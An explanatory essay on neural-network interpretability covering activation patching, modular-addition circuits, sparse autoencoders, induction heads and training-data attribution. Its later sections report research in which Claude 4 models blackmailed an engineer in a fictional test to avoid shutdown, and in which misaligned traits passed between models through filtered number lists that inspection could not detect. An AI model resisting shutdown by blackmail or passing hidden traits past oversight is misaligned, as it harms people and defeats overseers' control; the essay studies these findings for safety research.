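A thing can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. To test for misrepresentation, researchers take the units' activations for an applicant with heavy debts and insert them while the model is processing an applicant with none. If the units represent heavy debt, the model should score the second applicant as if she were deep in debt.

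### Overwriting one step

Inserting activations from one run into another is called activation patching, and it is a common way to test a claimed mechanism. Suppose researchers think that missed payments affect the loan score through six units in the second layer. They could test this as follows:

1. Run the model on the applicant's form, which has three missed payments. The score is 0.31.
2. Run it on a copy of the form with no missed payments. The score is 0.12. Save the activations of the six units from this run.
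3. Run the original form again. When the calculation reaches the second layer, overwrite the six activations with the saved ones, and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the new score with the other two.
5. Repeat with other groups of units and other applicants.

If the patched score is 0.14, the patch removed 0.17 of the 0.19 difference, or about 89 percent, so most of the effect of the missed payments depends on these units. If the score stays at 0.31, either the claim is wrong or another part of the network compensated for the change. The researchers can also patch in the other direction, putting the activations for three missed payments into the run with none. If the score rises to nearly 0.31, the six units are enough to produce the effect.

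Patching is Woodward's kind of intervention, applied inside the network. A patched network may be in a state that no real form would produce, which is also a problem for the Shapley values that break correlations between features. Six of the network's units behave as if the applicant had missed no payments, while the rest behave as if she had missed three. Patching also shows which units an effect passes through, but not what those units compute. To test a claimed algorithm, researchers have to work out the values it predicts, substitute them for the network's own, and check whether the network still works.

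### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have tested such claims most thoroughly on a very small problem, addition with numbers that wrap around, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers that wrap around at 59.

They described two algorithms that give the same answers. Both place each number t on a circle at the angle wt, where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number. The clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the two angles. To do this it has to multiply coordinates, using identities such as

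cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b)).

It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the right answer.

The pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line, or which slice of the pizza, the midpoint is nearest to. The score for c is

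|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and it causes errors when the two numbers are opposite each other. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The networks avoid these errors by using several circles with different values of k.

Zhong and colleagues reported the clock in a network with ordinary attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each part of the input draws on the others. They reported the pizza in a network whose attention they had fixed to be uniform. When they isolated one circle in the pizza network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75 percent. When they cut each network down to its three main circles, the pizza network got 91.4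 percent of sums right and the clock network still got all of them right.

Without such damage, both networks answered all 3,481 possible sums correctly, so there were no unfamiliar inputs on which their answers could have differed. Their outputs did differ in the scores they gave the right answer. In the pizza network, this score depended heavily on the gap between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher value means the score depends less on the gap, and measured 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. This measure uses only outputs, so someone could have told the networks apart without looking inside them, provided they could see all the scores and not just the answers.

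Many of Zhong and colleagues' other networks used neither algorithm. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and 6 to 12 percent of the deeper ones did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "explanatory optimism" for the conjecture that people can understand whatever matters in a network's algorithms. They say mechanistic interpretability depends on some version of this conjecture, but they don't argue that it is true.

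### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one method, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on. Those that leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on, so the only number below 91 that meets both conditions is 10.

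In the networks, each neuron responds to a set of numbers that are close together once the circle is reordered to suit the neuron's frequency, k. Combining a few frequencies leaves one answer. McCracken and colleagues proved that m randomly chosen frequencies separate the right answer's score from every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

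where n is the number at which the sums wrap around. With n = 59, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, four frequencies are enough. They also replaced the networks' neurons with the simple waves that their theory describes, and accuracy stayed the same across a wide range of architectures and training settings. This is a stronger test than deleting a part and watching the answers get worse.

They compare the two circuits to two programs that run the same search but store their data differently. On this view, whether the networks compute the same thing depends on how detailed the description is.

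In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the values entering the first layer of neurons after attention. The clock algorithm would arrange these values in a circle, but in both networks they formed a filled disc, as expected from the pizza algorithm, and two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the variation. They also proved that if each neuron adds one wave for each input number, and the timing of the two waves follows the same distribution, the values must form either a disc or the surface of a doughnut. They found the doughnut in a simpler network that receives the two numbers side by side. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

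This is a problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who had given Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition as an example of a faithful explanation. Nanda and colleagues had supported their account by disabling parts of the network, and the field had treated it as a model case. The dispute shows that an explanation can pass such tests and still get an intermediate step wrong. Finding this out took a closer look at the activations, because the network's answers alone would not have revealed it.

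### The same skull from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer case of networks with equal outputs and different internals. It studies small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole image, so the image shows the network's output for every input in its domain. Each neuron's activations can be displayed as an image in the same way.

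A network that draws a skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from a set of 15, with no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network to copy the skull. It had the same architecture as a layered version of the first network but started from new random weights. The two networks' pictures look identical.

The networks are very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the copy, the neurons show disordered patchwork patterns, and symmetry appears only in the output layer. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), a follow-up, describes the same contrast between a Picbreeder butterfly and its trained copy.

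The picture covers every input, so there are no new inputs on which the skull networks could disagree. They differ in how they respond to changes in their weights. Varying a single weight in the Picbreeder network can open or close the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing a weight in the copy distorts the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues chose the printed examples to show both networks at their best, but they also published all the others. They looked for order in the copy by analysing combinations of neurons as well, and still found signs of disorder.

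The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to know why a certain pixel is white. It matters more to an engineer who plans to keep training the network, because a small change to the weights could affect the two skulls very differently. A bank that updates its loan model every year is in a similar position.

Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that disorder of this kind also harms large models. Their evidence includes a test in which GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They interpret this as a sign that the model used separate procedures where it should have used one. They acknowledge that such signs become subtler or disappear in larger models, but argue that the internal disorder could remain. Testing this would require examining the internals of those models.

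### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) provides more direct evidence that internal differences can matter outside the training distribution. It examines small transformers trained either to classify strings of brackets or to turn English statements into questions. In both tasks, a model can learn a rule based on nested structure or a shallower one. For example, a model that only counts brackets would classify "))((" as balanced because it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while a model that tracks nesting would not.

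Across a population of models, attention patterns on familiar inputs predicted which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar ones, so the internal difference mattered. But when the researchers tested for causation, some of the patterns that predicted the nested rule seemed to make a model less likely to follow it.

A pattern can predict the nested rule even while suppressing it, just as the number of fire engines at a fire predicts the damage although the engines reduce it. This raises a problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, which excludes correlations however well they predict. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* argues instead that predicting a model's behaviour can be valuable whether or not the explanation is faithful to its mechanism. A regulator who wants to know which loan models will fail in a recession might be satisfied with a reliable warning sign, but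 an engineer who wants to prevent the failure would need to know the cause, since removing a pattern that suppresses the nested rule could strengthen the rule.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think the field draws too sharp a line between mechanisms and behaviour. Researchers have to study behaviour to find out what needs explaining, and unusual errors, such as the pizza network's trouble with opposite numbers, can help them guess the algorithm.

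### When several circuits fit

In mechanistic interpretability, a circuit is a group of a network's parts that together carry out some task. Méloux and colleagues reported in 2025 that several incompatible circuits can fit the same network, which makes its internals harder to explain. Redundancy is one possible cause. For example, a loan model might have two routes by which missed payments raise the score, either of which can reproduce its decisions alone. One team may then find the first route and another team the second.

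*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two published studies of networks that learned to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks represent each permutation as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues concluded that the networks sort permutations into overlapping sets and use those sets to find the answer. Both explanations seemed valid for the same model, but they propose inconsistent mechanisms.

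*Evaluating Explanations* proposes criteria for choosing between such rivals, borrowed from the philosophy of science. Three of them matter most. The explanation should be simple. It should be fruitful, meaning that it gives a high probability to data that nobody had when they devised it. It should also be hard to vary, meaning that no small edit would improve its balance of fit and complexity. Formally, a hard-to-vary explanation E is a local maximum of

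log P(x | E) − k(E),

where x is the data the explanation was built to fit and k(E) measures its complexity. An explanation that its authors can patch up to fit any result will do badly on this measure. These criteria can rank the explanations of the permutation networks, but they don't guarantee a single winner. A function can have many local maxima.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless hold that each network has one underlying explanation. They adapt an argument from philosophers who defend belief in electrons on the grounds that the success of physics would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth. They reason that a network's success on new data would be equally miraculous if its internal structure corresponded to nothing in the world. Likewise, if an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations pass Harding's tests, it would be a strange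 coincidence if the explanation were badly wrong. This is a good reason to think that a successful explanation is roughly correct, but a weaker reason to think that only one is, because the argument would support two rivals that predicted equally well.

Williams and colleagues argue that there need not be one true way of dividing a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to find out, without asking which level is the real one. Researchers might likewise use one description of a network to control its outputs and another to detect deception. This reply works well for modular addition if the clock and the pizza are versions of one abstract method, since the general description and the detailed ones can all be true. It works less well for the permutation networks, because the two teams made conflicting claims about how the networks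 produce the same answers, and using both explanations for different purposes would not make both true.

The matter was still open in late 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, lists the relation between interpretation and truth among the field's unsolved problems. It also proposes a common framework for evaluating mechanistic claims, which researchers could at least use to put rival circuits through the same tests.

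### Features that depend on the seed

Large language models pose a further difficulty, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A popular remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each pattern of activations x as a sum

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

in which most of the amounts f are zero. The patterns d are the features, and researchers label each one by looking at the inputs that activate it. One feature might respond to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

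The features an autoencoder learns depend partly on choices unrelated to the model under study. With a larger n, one feature may split into several narrower ones, and researchers have no principled way to decide which version is right. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Paulo and Belrose that autoencoders can learn different features when they start from different random weights, and treats this as a limit on using an autoencoder as a stand-in for the full model. Barez and colleagues also list this instability among the method's failure modes.

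Pluralists reply that two different sets of features can both be accurate, just as a map of a city's streets and a map of its districts can. This seems fair when the sets differ only in how finely they divide the model's computation. But if a safety team finds a feature for deception with one seed and can't find it with another, it needs to know whether the model uses such a feature at all. Larger structures may be more stable. According to Biderman and colleagues, Tigges and colleagues found in 2024 that high-level mechanisms stay consistent across checkpoints and model sizes even when the details differ.

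Heap and colleagues raised a more serious worry in 2025, when they found that sparse autoencoders also produce plausible features from untrained networks. These networks have random weights, so the features can't be part of a learned algorithm and may only reflect patterns in the input text. A feature that is easy to label is therefore poor evidence of what training produced, unless it does better than the features of an untrained network of the same design.

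Harding's tests help explain the result. An untrained network can easily pass the information test, because random weights scramble an input without necessarily erasing it, but it can't meaningfully pass the use test, because it has no skill to lose. The finding is therefore a strong objection to studies that only label features, and a weaker one to studies that also remove or patch them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi would not expect any such method to be free of assumptions. A researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are rarely active and combine by addition. If that assumption is wrong for some network, the method may still return a tidy list of features.

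### What the system adds

Even a perfect account of the network covers only the applicant's score and not the bank's cutoff. One sentence can add the cutoff, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that for more complicated systems a model-level explanation may be badly incomplete. Some systems run a model many times and choose among the results, and others combine several models or let a model use tools. A feature inside the model may then only point to a process that takes place elsewhere. Where many AI agents interact, predicting the behaviour of the whole from one agent may be as hard as predicting the movement of a flock from one bird.

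This limitation comes from only one of the four conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that nothing prevents a causal-mechanistic explanation of a whole system, and that the field focuses on models by historical accident. A researcher could treat the network, the cutoff rule and the letter-writing software as parts of a larger mechanism and test each by intervening on it.

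## The case for explaining the training

Even a complete description of the loan system's mechanism would not explain why training produced that mechanism. A manager at the bank may want to know why the network penalizes missed payments so heavily, and whether next year's model will do the same. She can't learn this from the six units in the patching example, because the heavy penalty results from the old loan records and how the training run used them.

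Naomi Saphra, a computer scientist who studies how language models develop, says in a Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), that most researchers who look inside models want to know how a model works, while she wants to know why it works that way. In a 2023 essay for The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, she criticized methods that examine only a model's final state. She compared them to an old European belief that a bird was honoured to find a cuckoo's egg in its nest. People could see the bird feed the cuckoo chick ahead of its own young, but because they didn't know how the cuckoo's habits had evolved, they thought the bird was being a gracious host when it had been tricked.

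### Leftovers from early training

Some parts of a trained network may resemble the human tailbone, which has lost its original function. In networks that classify images, for example, some neurons respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. The network does not seem to need these neurons, since performance improved when researchers intervened during training to stop them from forming. Biderman and colleagues credit a 2023 study by Ranadive and colleagues with the explanation that the neurons are remnants of an early stage of training.

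Researchers who study internals could argue for catching such neurons with the use test, which needs no training records. Saphra thinks this test is less precise than it looks. If a model becomes much worse at French when a researcher switches off one neuron, the neuron may be responsible for French, or it may just interact strongly with many other parts. Training offers a further check, because a structure that produces an ability should appear at about the same time as the ability, as syntactic attention and grammatical skill did in one language model.

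She needed this check in her own work. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers with different seeds and found that the models fell into distinct clusters, which generalized to new inputs in different ways. They suspected that some training runs had become trapped, but models in the weaker cluster might simply have been slower to reach the better one. They couldn't tell which from the finished models alone. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some others moved to the better cluster.

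### One account for many models

Biderman and colleagues distinguish asking why a model did something on a particular input from asking why it developed a behaviour. Answering the first question is useful to a company that has to satisfy customers or regulators. They consider the second more scientific because an answer can apply to every model that the training process produces. If the bank retrains its loan network, a description of the network's six units may be out of date, but an account of how missed payments in the records lead to a penalty in the model could still hold.

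They also think that neglecting the second question leads to poor fixes. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 returned mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model remained biased.

They propose three abilities as signs of progress towards a science of training, each harder than the one before.

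The first is predicting a property of a model before its training run ends, and ideally before it begins. Developers can already do this for the loss, which is the model's average error on its training task, using formulas called scaling laws that estimate it from the model's size and the computing budget. Other properties are harder to predict, such as which passages a large language model will memorize word for word. When researchers tried to forecast this, checkpoints from partway through the run gave better forecasts than smaller models that had finished training, but neither was good enough, and the problem is still open.

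The second is intervening during training. If a model is starting to memorize private information, its developers could change the remaining data before the information is fully memorized. The third is designing a training procedure that reliably produces a chosen property. For example, a developer might want the share of women in an image generator's pictures of each profession to match US labour statistics. Using the same proportions in the training pictures doesn't achieve this, and according to Biderman and colleagues, no known training method does.

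None of these abilities amounts to an explanation. An engineer could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good recipe by trying thousands, without knowing why either worked. Biderman and colleagues accept this and treat the abilities as necessary but not sufficient signs of understanding.

### Induction heads

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes research on how learned algorithms emerge and change during training. The basic method is to run the same tests on a series of checkpoints. The best-known example concerns the induction head, a small circuit in language models that continues repeated patterns.

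A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its attention layers contain units called heads, each of which moves information from some tokens to others. Suppose that each word is one token, and that a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and has now reached "Mrs" again. The circuit works as follows:

1. A head in an early layer gives every token a record of the token before it, so "Dursley" now carries the information that "Mrs" came just before.
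2. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer searches for a token with "Mrs" in its record, and finds "Dursley".
3. This second head, the induction head, raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, even in a random string, so it is different from a memorized table of common phrases.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that this circuit might be the main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text without any change to its weights. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models of many sizes, this advantage was below 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) early in training, jumped to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed level. Induction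 heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which can't form the circuit because it needs two heads in succession, never made the jump.

Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture to see whether the two developments would move together. A head finds tokens by comparing what it is looking for with a list of numbers attached to each token, called the key. They let each head blend a token's key k with the key of the token before it:

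new kⱼ = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁,

where the network learns s, a number between 0 and 1. This makes the first step of the circuit unnecessary. One-layer models now acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. Disabling induction heads in small models built only from attention layers removed almost all of it.

For large models, the evidence was correlational and came from as few as 15 points in training. Olsson and colleagues warned that some other change, such as the network learning to chain its layers together, could have produced both the induction heads and in-context learning. The timing also depends on the training set-up. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the heads emerge more slowly when the training texts are longer.

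Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that in-context learning can disappear as training continues. They trained small transformers on sequences of eight labeled handwritten characters, followed by a ninth character to label. A network could copy the label from a matching character in the sequence, or it could memorize every character's label in its weights. To tell which it was doing, they gave characters random new labels that only the sequence revealed. The networks first learned to copy, then gradually lost this skill and relied on memorized labels, although their training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the decline began. The networks were small and the data artificial, and a common training technique that penalizes large weights seemed to prevent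 the decline. Still, the result shows that an account based on a few early checkpoints can be wrong about the finished model.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose activations encode the task that a prompt demonstrates. If a prompt lists countries with their capitals, for instance, these heads encode something like "give the capital". In 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, they disabled each kind of head and measured few-shot accuracy, the share of new cases a model gets right after ten worked examples. Disabling function vector heads reduced accuracy sharply. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads had about as little effect as disabling random heads, as long as the strongest function vector heads stayed on.

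Part of the disagreement arose because "in-context learning" had been used to mean two different things. Olsson and colleagues had measured how much a model's predictions improve over the course of a text, and in most of the larger models induction heads did matter more for that improvement than function vector heads.

The checkpoints showed how attention heads changed during training, which the finished models couldn't have shown. In Pythia, a family of models released with their checkpoints, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function vector heads started out as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler circuit helps a network learn the more complex one. If so, induction heads would help explain why a large model developed few-shot learning while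 contributing little to how the finished model does it. Yin and Steinhardt note that removing induction heads during training would test this, by showing whether function vector heads still form.

This result also weakens the argument from timing. Few-shot accuracy began to rise just when induction heads appeared, so a researcher who relied on Saphra's check alone would have credited induction heads with the finished model's ability. Interventions on the finished network were needed to show otherwise.

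### From a training example to an output

Another approach links an output directly to the training data, without describing the circuits that training produces. Pfahler and Morik (2022), in *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process*, proposed extending the usual question to "Why did the model *learn* to compute this output?" If an engineer saves every change that a training run makes to the weights, she can work out how much each step adds to a unit's value for a given input, then add up the contributions from steps that used the same example. They also noted that in credit scoring, a bank can't show an applicant other people's loan records. It could instead show the total contributions of whole classes of borrowers.

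Adding up the steps doesn't reveal what would have happened without an example, though, because every later step would have changed too. Estimating that effect is the aim of predictive data attribution. Give each of n training examples a weight wᵢ (a setting of the training run, separate from the network's own weights), where 1 means that training uses the example normally and 0 means that it leaves the example out. Let f(w) be some output of the model that results, such as the applicant's score. Retraining for every possible w would cost too much, so researchers use the approximation

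f(w) ≈ f(1, …, 1) + Σ (∂f/∂wᵢ) · (wᵢ − 1),

with the derivatives taken where every weight is 1. These derivatives are the influence function. If an old loan record has a derivative of 0.02, the formula predicts that training without it would lower the applicant's score by 0.02.

The derivative is hard to compute for a neural network. Koh and Liang's well-known 2017 method estimates it from the shape of the training objective around the finished weights, so it does not account for the order of the training data. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, instead computed it through every step of the training run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) calls this a gradient "taken through the entire training procedure", and notes that one such calculation can be used to predict the effect of removing any subset of the data.

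To test their method, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1 percent of the training examples, retrained the model, and compared its actual losses with the predicted ones. The correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they trained further on examples of instructions and responses, the correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

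The method can attribute a short phase of a language model's training quite accurately, but not yet the full run. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the calculation for a full run broke down on a language model with 86 million weights. After a correction, the scores correlated with the results of retraining at only 0.17 to 0.22. For stretches of 100 steps in a model with 152 million weights, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.99.

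### Two questions about the same example

The question of what a training example contributed can mean two things, and a very small model shows why. The model is a single number that starts at 0 and moves halfway to each data point. If the points come in the order 2, 4, 10, it moves to 1, then to 2.5, then to 6.25. Without the point 2, it would have moved to 2 and then to 6, so that point contributed +0.25. In the order 10, 4, 2, the model ends at 3.25. Without the point 2 it would have ended at 4.5, so the same point contributed −1.25.

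| Order | Result | Result without 2 | Contribution of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 10 | 6.25 | 6 | +0.25 |
| 2, 10, 4 | 4.75 | 4.5 | +0.25 |
| 4, 2, 10 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 10, 2, 4 | 3.75 | 4.5 | −0.75 |
| 10, 4, 2 | 3.25 | 4.5 | −1.25 |
| 4, 10, 2 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Average | 4.67 | 5.25 | −0.58 |

Including the point 2 lowers the result by 0.58 on average, which is the relevant figure for someone about to train a new model with a random order. But if the actual run used the order 2, 4, 10, including the point raised the result by 0.25, so the average has the wrong sign for that run.

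The influence function gives exactly +0.25 for this run because the result depends linearly on the weight of the point 2. It is less accurate for groups of points. The point 4 contributed +0.75 to the same run, so the formula predicts a result of 5.25 if both points are removed, but the true result is 5.

Ilyas and Engstrom call the question about the actual run single-model attribution. They fix the starting weights, the order of the data and every other random choice, so that only the data can change the outcome. If those choices vary, part of the difference between models comes from them rather than from the data, and no method can attribute that part to any example. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse the two questions. The applicant refused by the loan model is asking about the actual run, since that run produced the weights that scored her. The manager who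 wonders whether to drop an old set of records before next year's training needs the average, which she can get by repeating the single-run calculation with many seeds.

### A preference for owls

Even perfect attribution would only identify the examples that mattered. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where reading such examples doesn't show why they mattered.

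Researchers told a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted entirely of numbers in a strict format. Then they trained a copy of the original model, the student, on those lists. When they asked the student about its favourite animal, it named owls much more often than it had before the training. The method also passed on misaligned behaviour, even after they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Neither manual inspection nor other language models could reliably detect the traits in the data.

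The student's starting weights mattered. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not one based on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. A data attribution method might correctly trace the owl preference to the lists of numbers, but an explanation would also have to include where the lists came from and which model trained on them.

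Later results differ on how much the two models must share. The version of the study in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports that transfer requires base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched". *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer in both directions between two Pythia models of different sizes, which can't have started with the same weights. The theorem allows this because it shows that shared starting weights are sufficient for transfer in a small training step, not that they are necessary.

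Transfer between different model families seems much weaker, where it happens at all. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on a million lists of numbers from a Qwen2.5 teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen2.5 student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, while a student based on Llama 3.1 did so in only a few percent. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student got better at counting letters after training on ordinary text from a more skilled teacher with the same base model, but a student with a different base model did not improve. One proposed reason, from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), is that the teacher's trait corresponds to a direction in its activations that is partly specific to the model.

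The training method can matter as well. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small correction to add to them. In their tests on open models, traits passed to the student only when the correction was neither too small nor too large, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. A student trained to like wolves mentioned them in 50 percent of answers when its opening instructions were the same as in training and in 13 percent when it had none, compared with 9 percent for the original model. On this evidence, a full explanation of a student's fondness for wolves includes the teacher, the starting weights, the training method and the wording of the prompt.

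### Changing the data to find a cause

Developers can use experiments on training to work out why a large model misbehaves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such experiments at Anthropic, whose Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered three possible causes. The training meant to make Claude behave well might have accidentally rewarded this behaviour. The behaviour might have spread from other training, such as training for skills. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned earlier from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous machines.

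The researchers came to favour the explanation that the safety training had left a gap. Nearly all of that training had consisted of conversations, while the test had the model act on its own using software tools. The model also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. When the researchers trained an early version of the model on stories about well-behaved AIs and left the later training unchanged, misbehaviour became less common, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

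They then compared kinds of training data on three such scenarios, where Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time. About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations lowered this only to 15 percent. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3 percent, and a larger set of them to about 1 percent. The most efficient data were conversations in which a user faced a moral dilemma and the AI gave advice. Just 3 million tokens of these matched the result of 85 million tokens of the examples that resembled the test. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate went back up to 19 percent.

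These are interventions in Woodward's sense, with the training data as the cause and the misbehaviour as the effect. They provide good evidence about what reduces the behaviour but weaker evidence about what produced it, just as aspirin curing a headache doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused it. To rule out the first two causes, Kutasov and colleagues point out that further reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good outputs, improved the model's behaviour. But they used only tasks aimed at harmless behaviour, so this seems to count more against the first cause than against the second. They also acknowledge that they can't fully explain why some of their methods work.

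### Missing records and different seeds

Kutasov and colleagues could do this because they worked for the developer, but outsiders rarely can. Saphra says that even companies that allow some access to a model's internals seldom share checkpoints, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is rarer still. A legal duty to publish a summary of the training content wouldn't give outsiders checkpoints or multiple training runs. Nief and colleagues ran into the same problem on a smaller scale. They worked on open models because Cloud and colleagues had trained some of their models through an OpenAI service that gives no details of its training method.

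Public records can also be wrong. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that a set of Pythia models did not have different random starting weights, although they were released as having them. Any study that used those models to measure the effect of starting weights would not have measured that effect.

This objection is about who can give an explanation, not what an explanation should contain. If the bank lost its old loan records, there would still be a reason why its model penalizes missed payments, even if nobody could find it.

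Variation between seeds is a more serious problem for the claim that one account of training covers every model. If two runs with the same data produce models that behave differently, an account of what the runs have in common can't explain the difference. Biderman and colleagues say that researchers who compare models across seeds are treating the details of each seed as noise, and should make that choice deliberately. If a behaviour appears in 30 percent of runs, the general account can only give a probability, much like Hempel's statistical explanations. Explaining why a particular model has the behaviour requires examining that model's own run and seed. Saphra adds that the variation is useful, because a structure and a behaviour that occur together across many seeds are more likely to have a real connection.

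*Interpretability Creationism* grants that some statements about a model need no training records, such as that a neuron activates in the presence of a certain property. People knew that eyes see and hearts pump blood long before Darwin, though the essay adds that they also wrongly believed brains were for cooling. It also holds that observing training is not enough to establish a cause. Claims about training may also need experiments, like those in which biologists deliberately expose bacteria to antibiotics to study resistance.

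### A theory of learning

Sceptics doubt that any general account of training is possible, because neural networks are too complicated and training is too random. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a paper from April 2026, argue that such a theory is already emerging. They point out that nothing about training is hidden. An engineer can write down the network, the data and the objective L, along with the rule that updates the weights θ at each step,

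θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ),

where ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. She can also record every weight and activation. The difficulty is that all these parts interact in complicated ways.

Proponents of a theory of training cite simplified networks whose training equations have exact solutions, limiting cases such as infinitely wide networks, simple empirical laws such as those that predict loss, methods for isolating the effects of settings like the step size, and patterns that recur across very different networks. They call the future theory learning mechanics, and expect it to relate to mechanistic interpretability as physics relates to biology.

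That is a reason for optimism about predicting and designing training, although the evidence is strongest for simplified networks and for quantities such as the loss. Simon and colleagues want a theory of coarse averages, and expect it to fail in many small or specially constructed cases. Even if it succeeds, it may help more with the manager's question about next year's model than with the applicant's question about one score from one set of weights.

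## The case for covering every stage

Someone who finds all three cases persuasive may conclude that an explanation should cover the inputs, the internal computation and the training. Sokol and Flach argue that any step from the data to the prediction can be opaque, so a comprehensive explanation may have to discuss how people gathered and prepared the data, what assumptions went into the model, and what its predictions mean.

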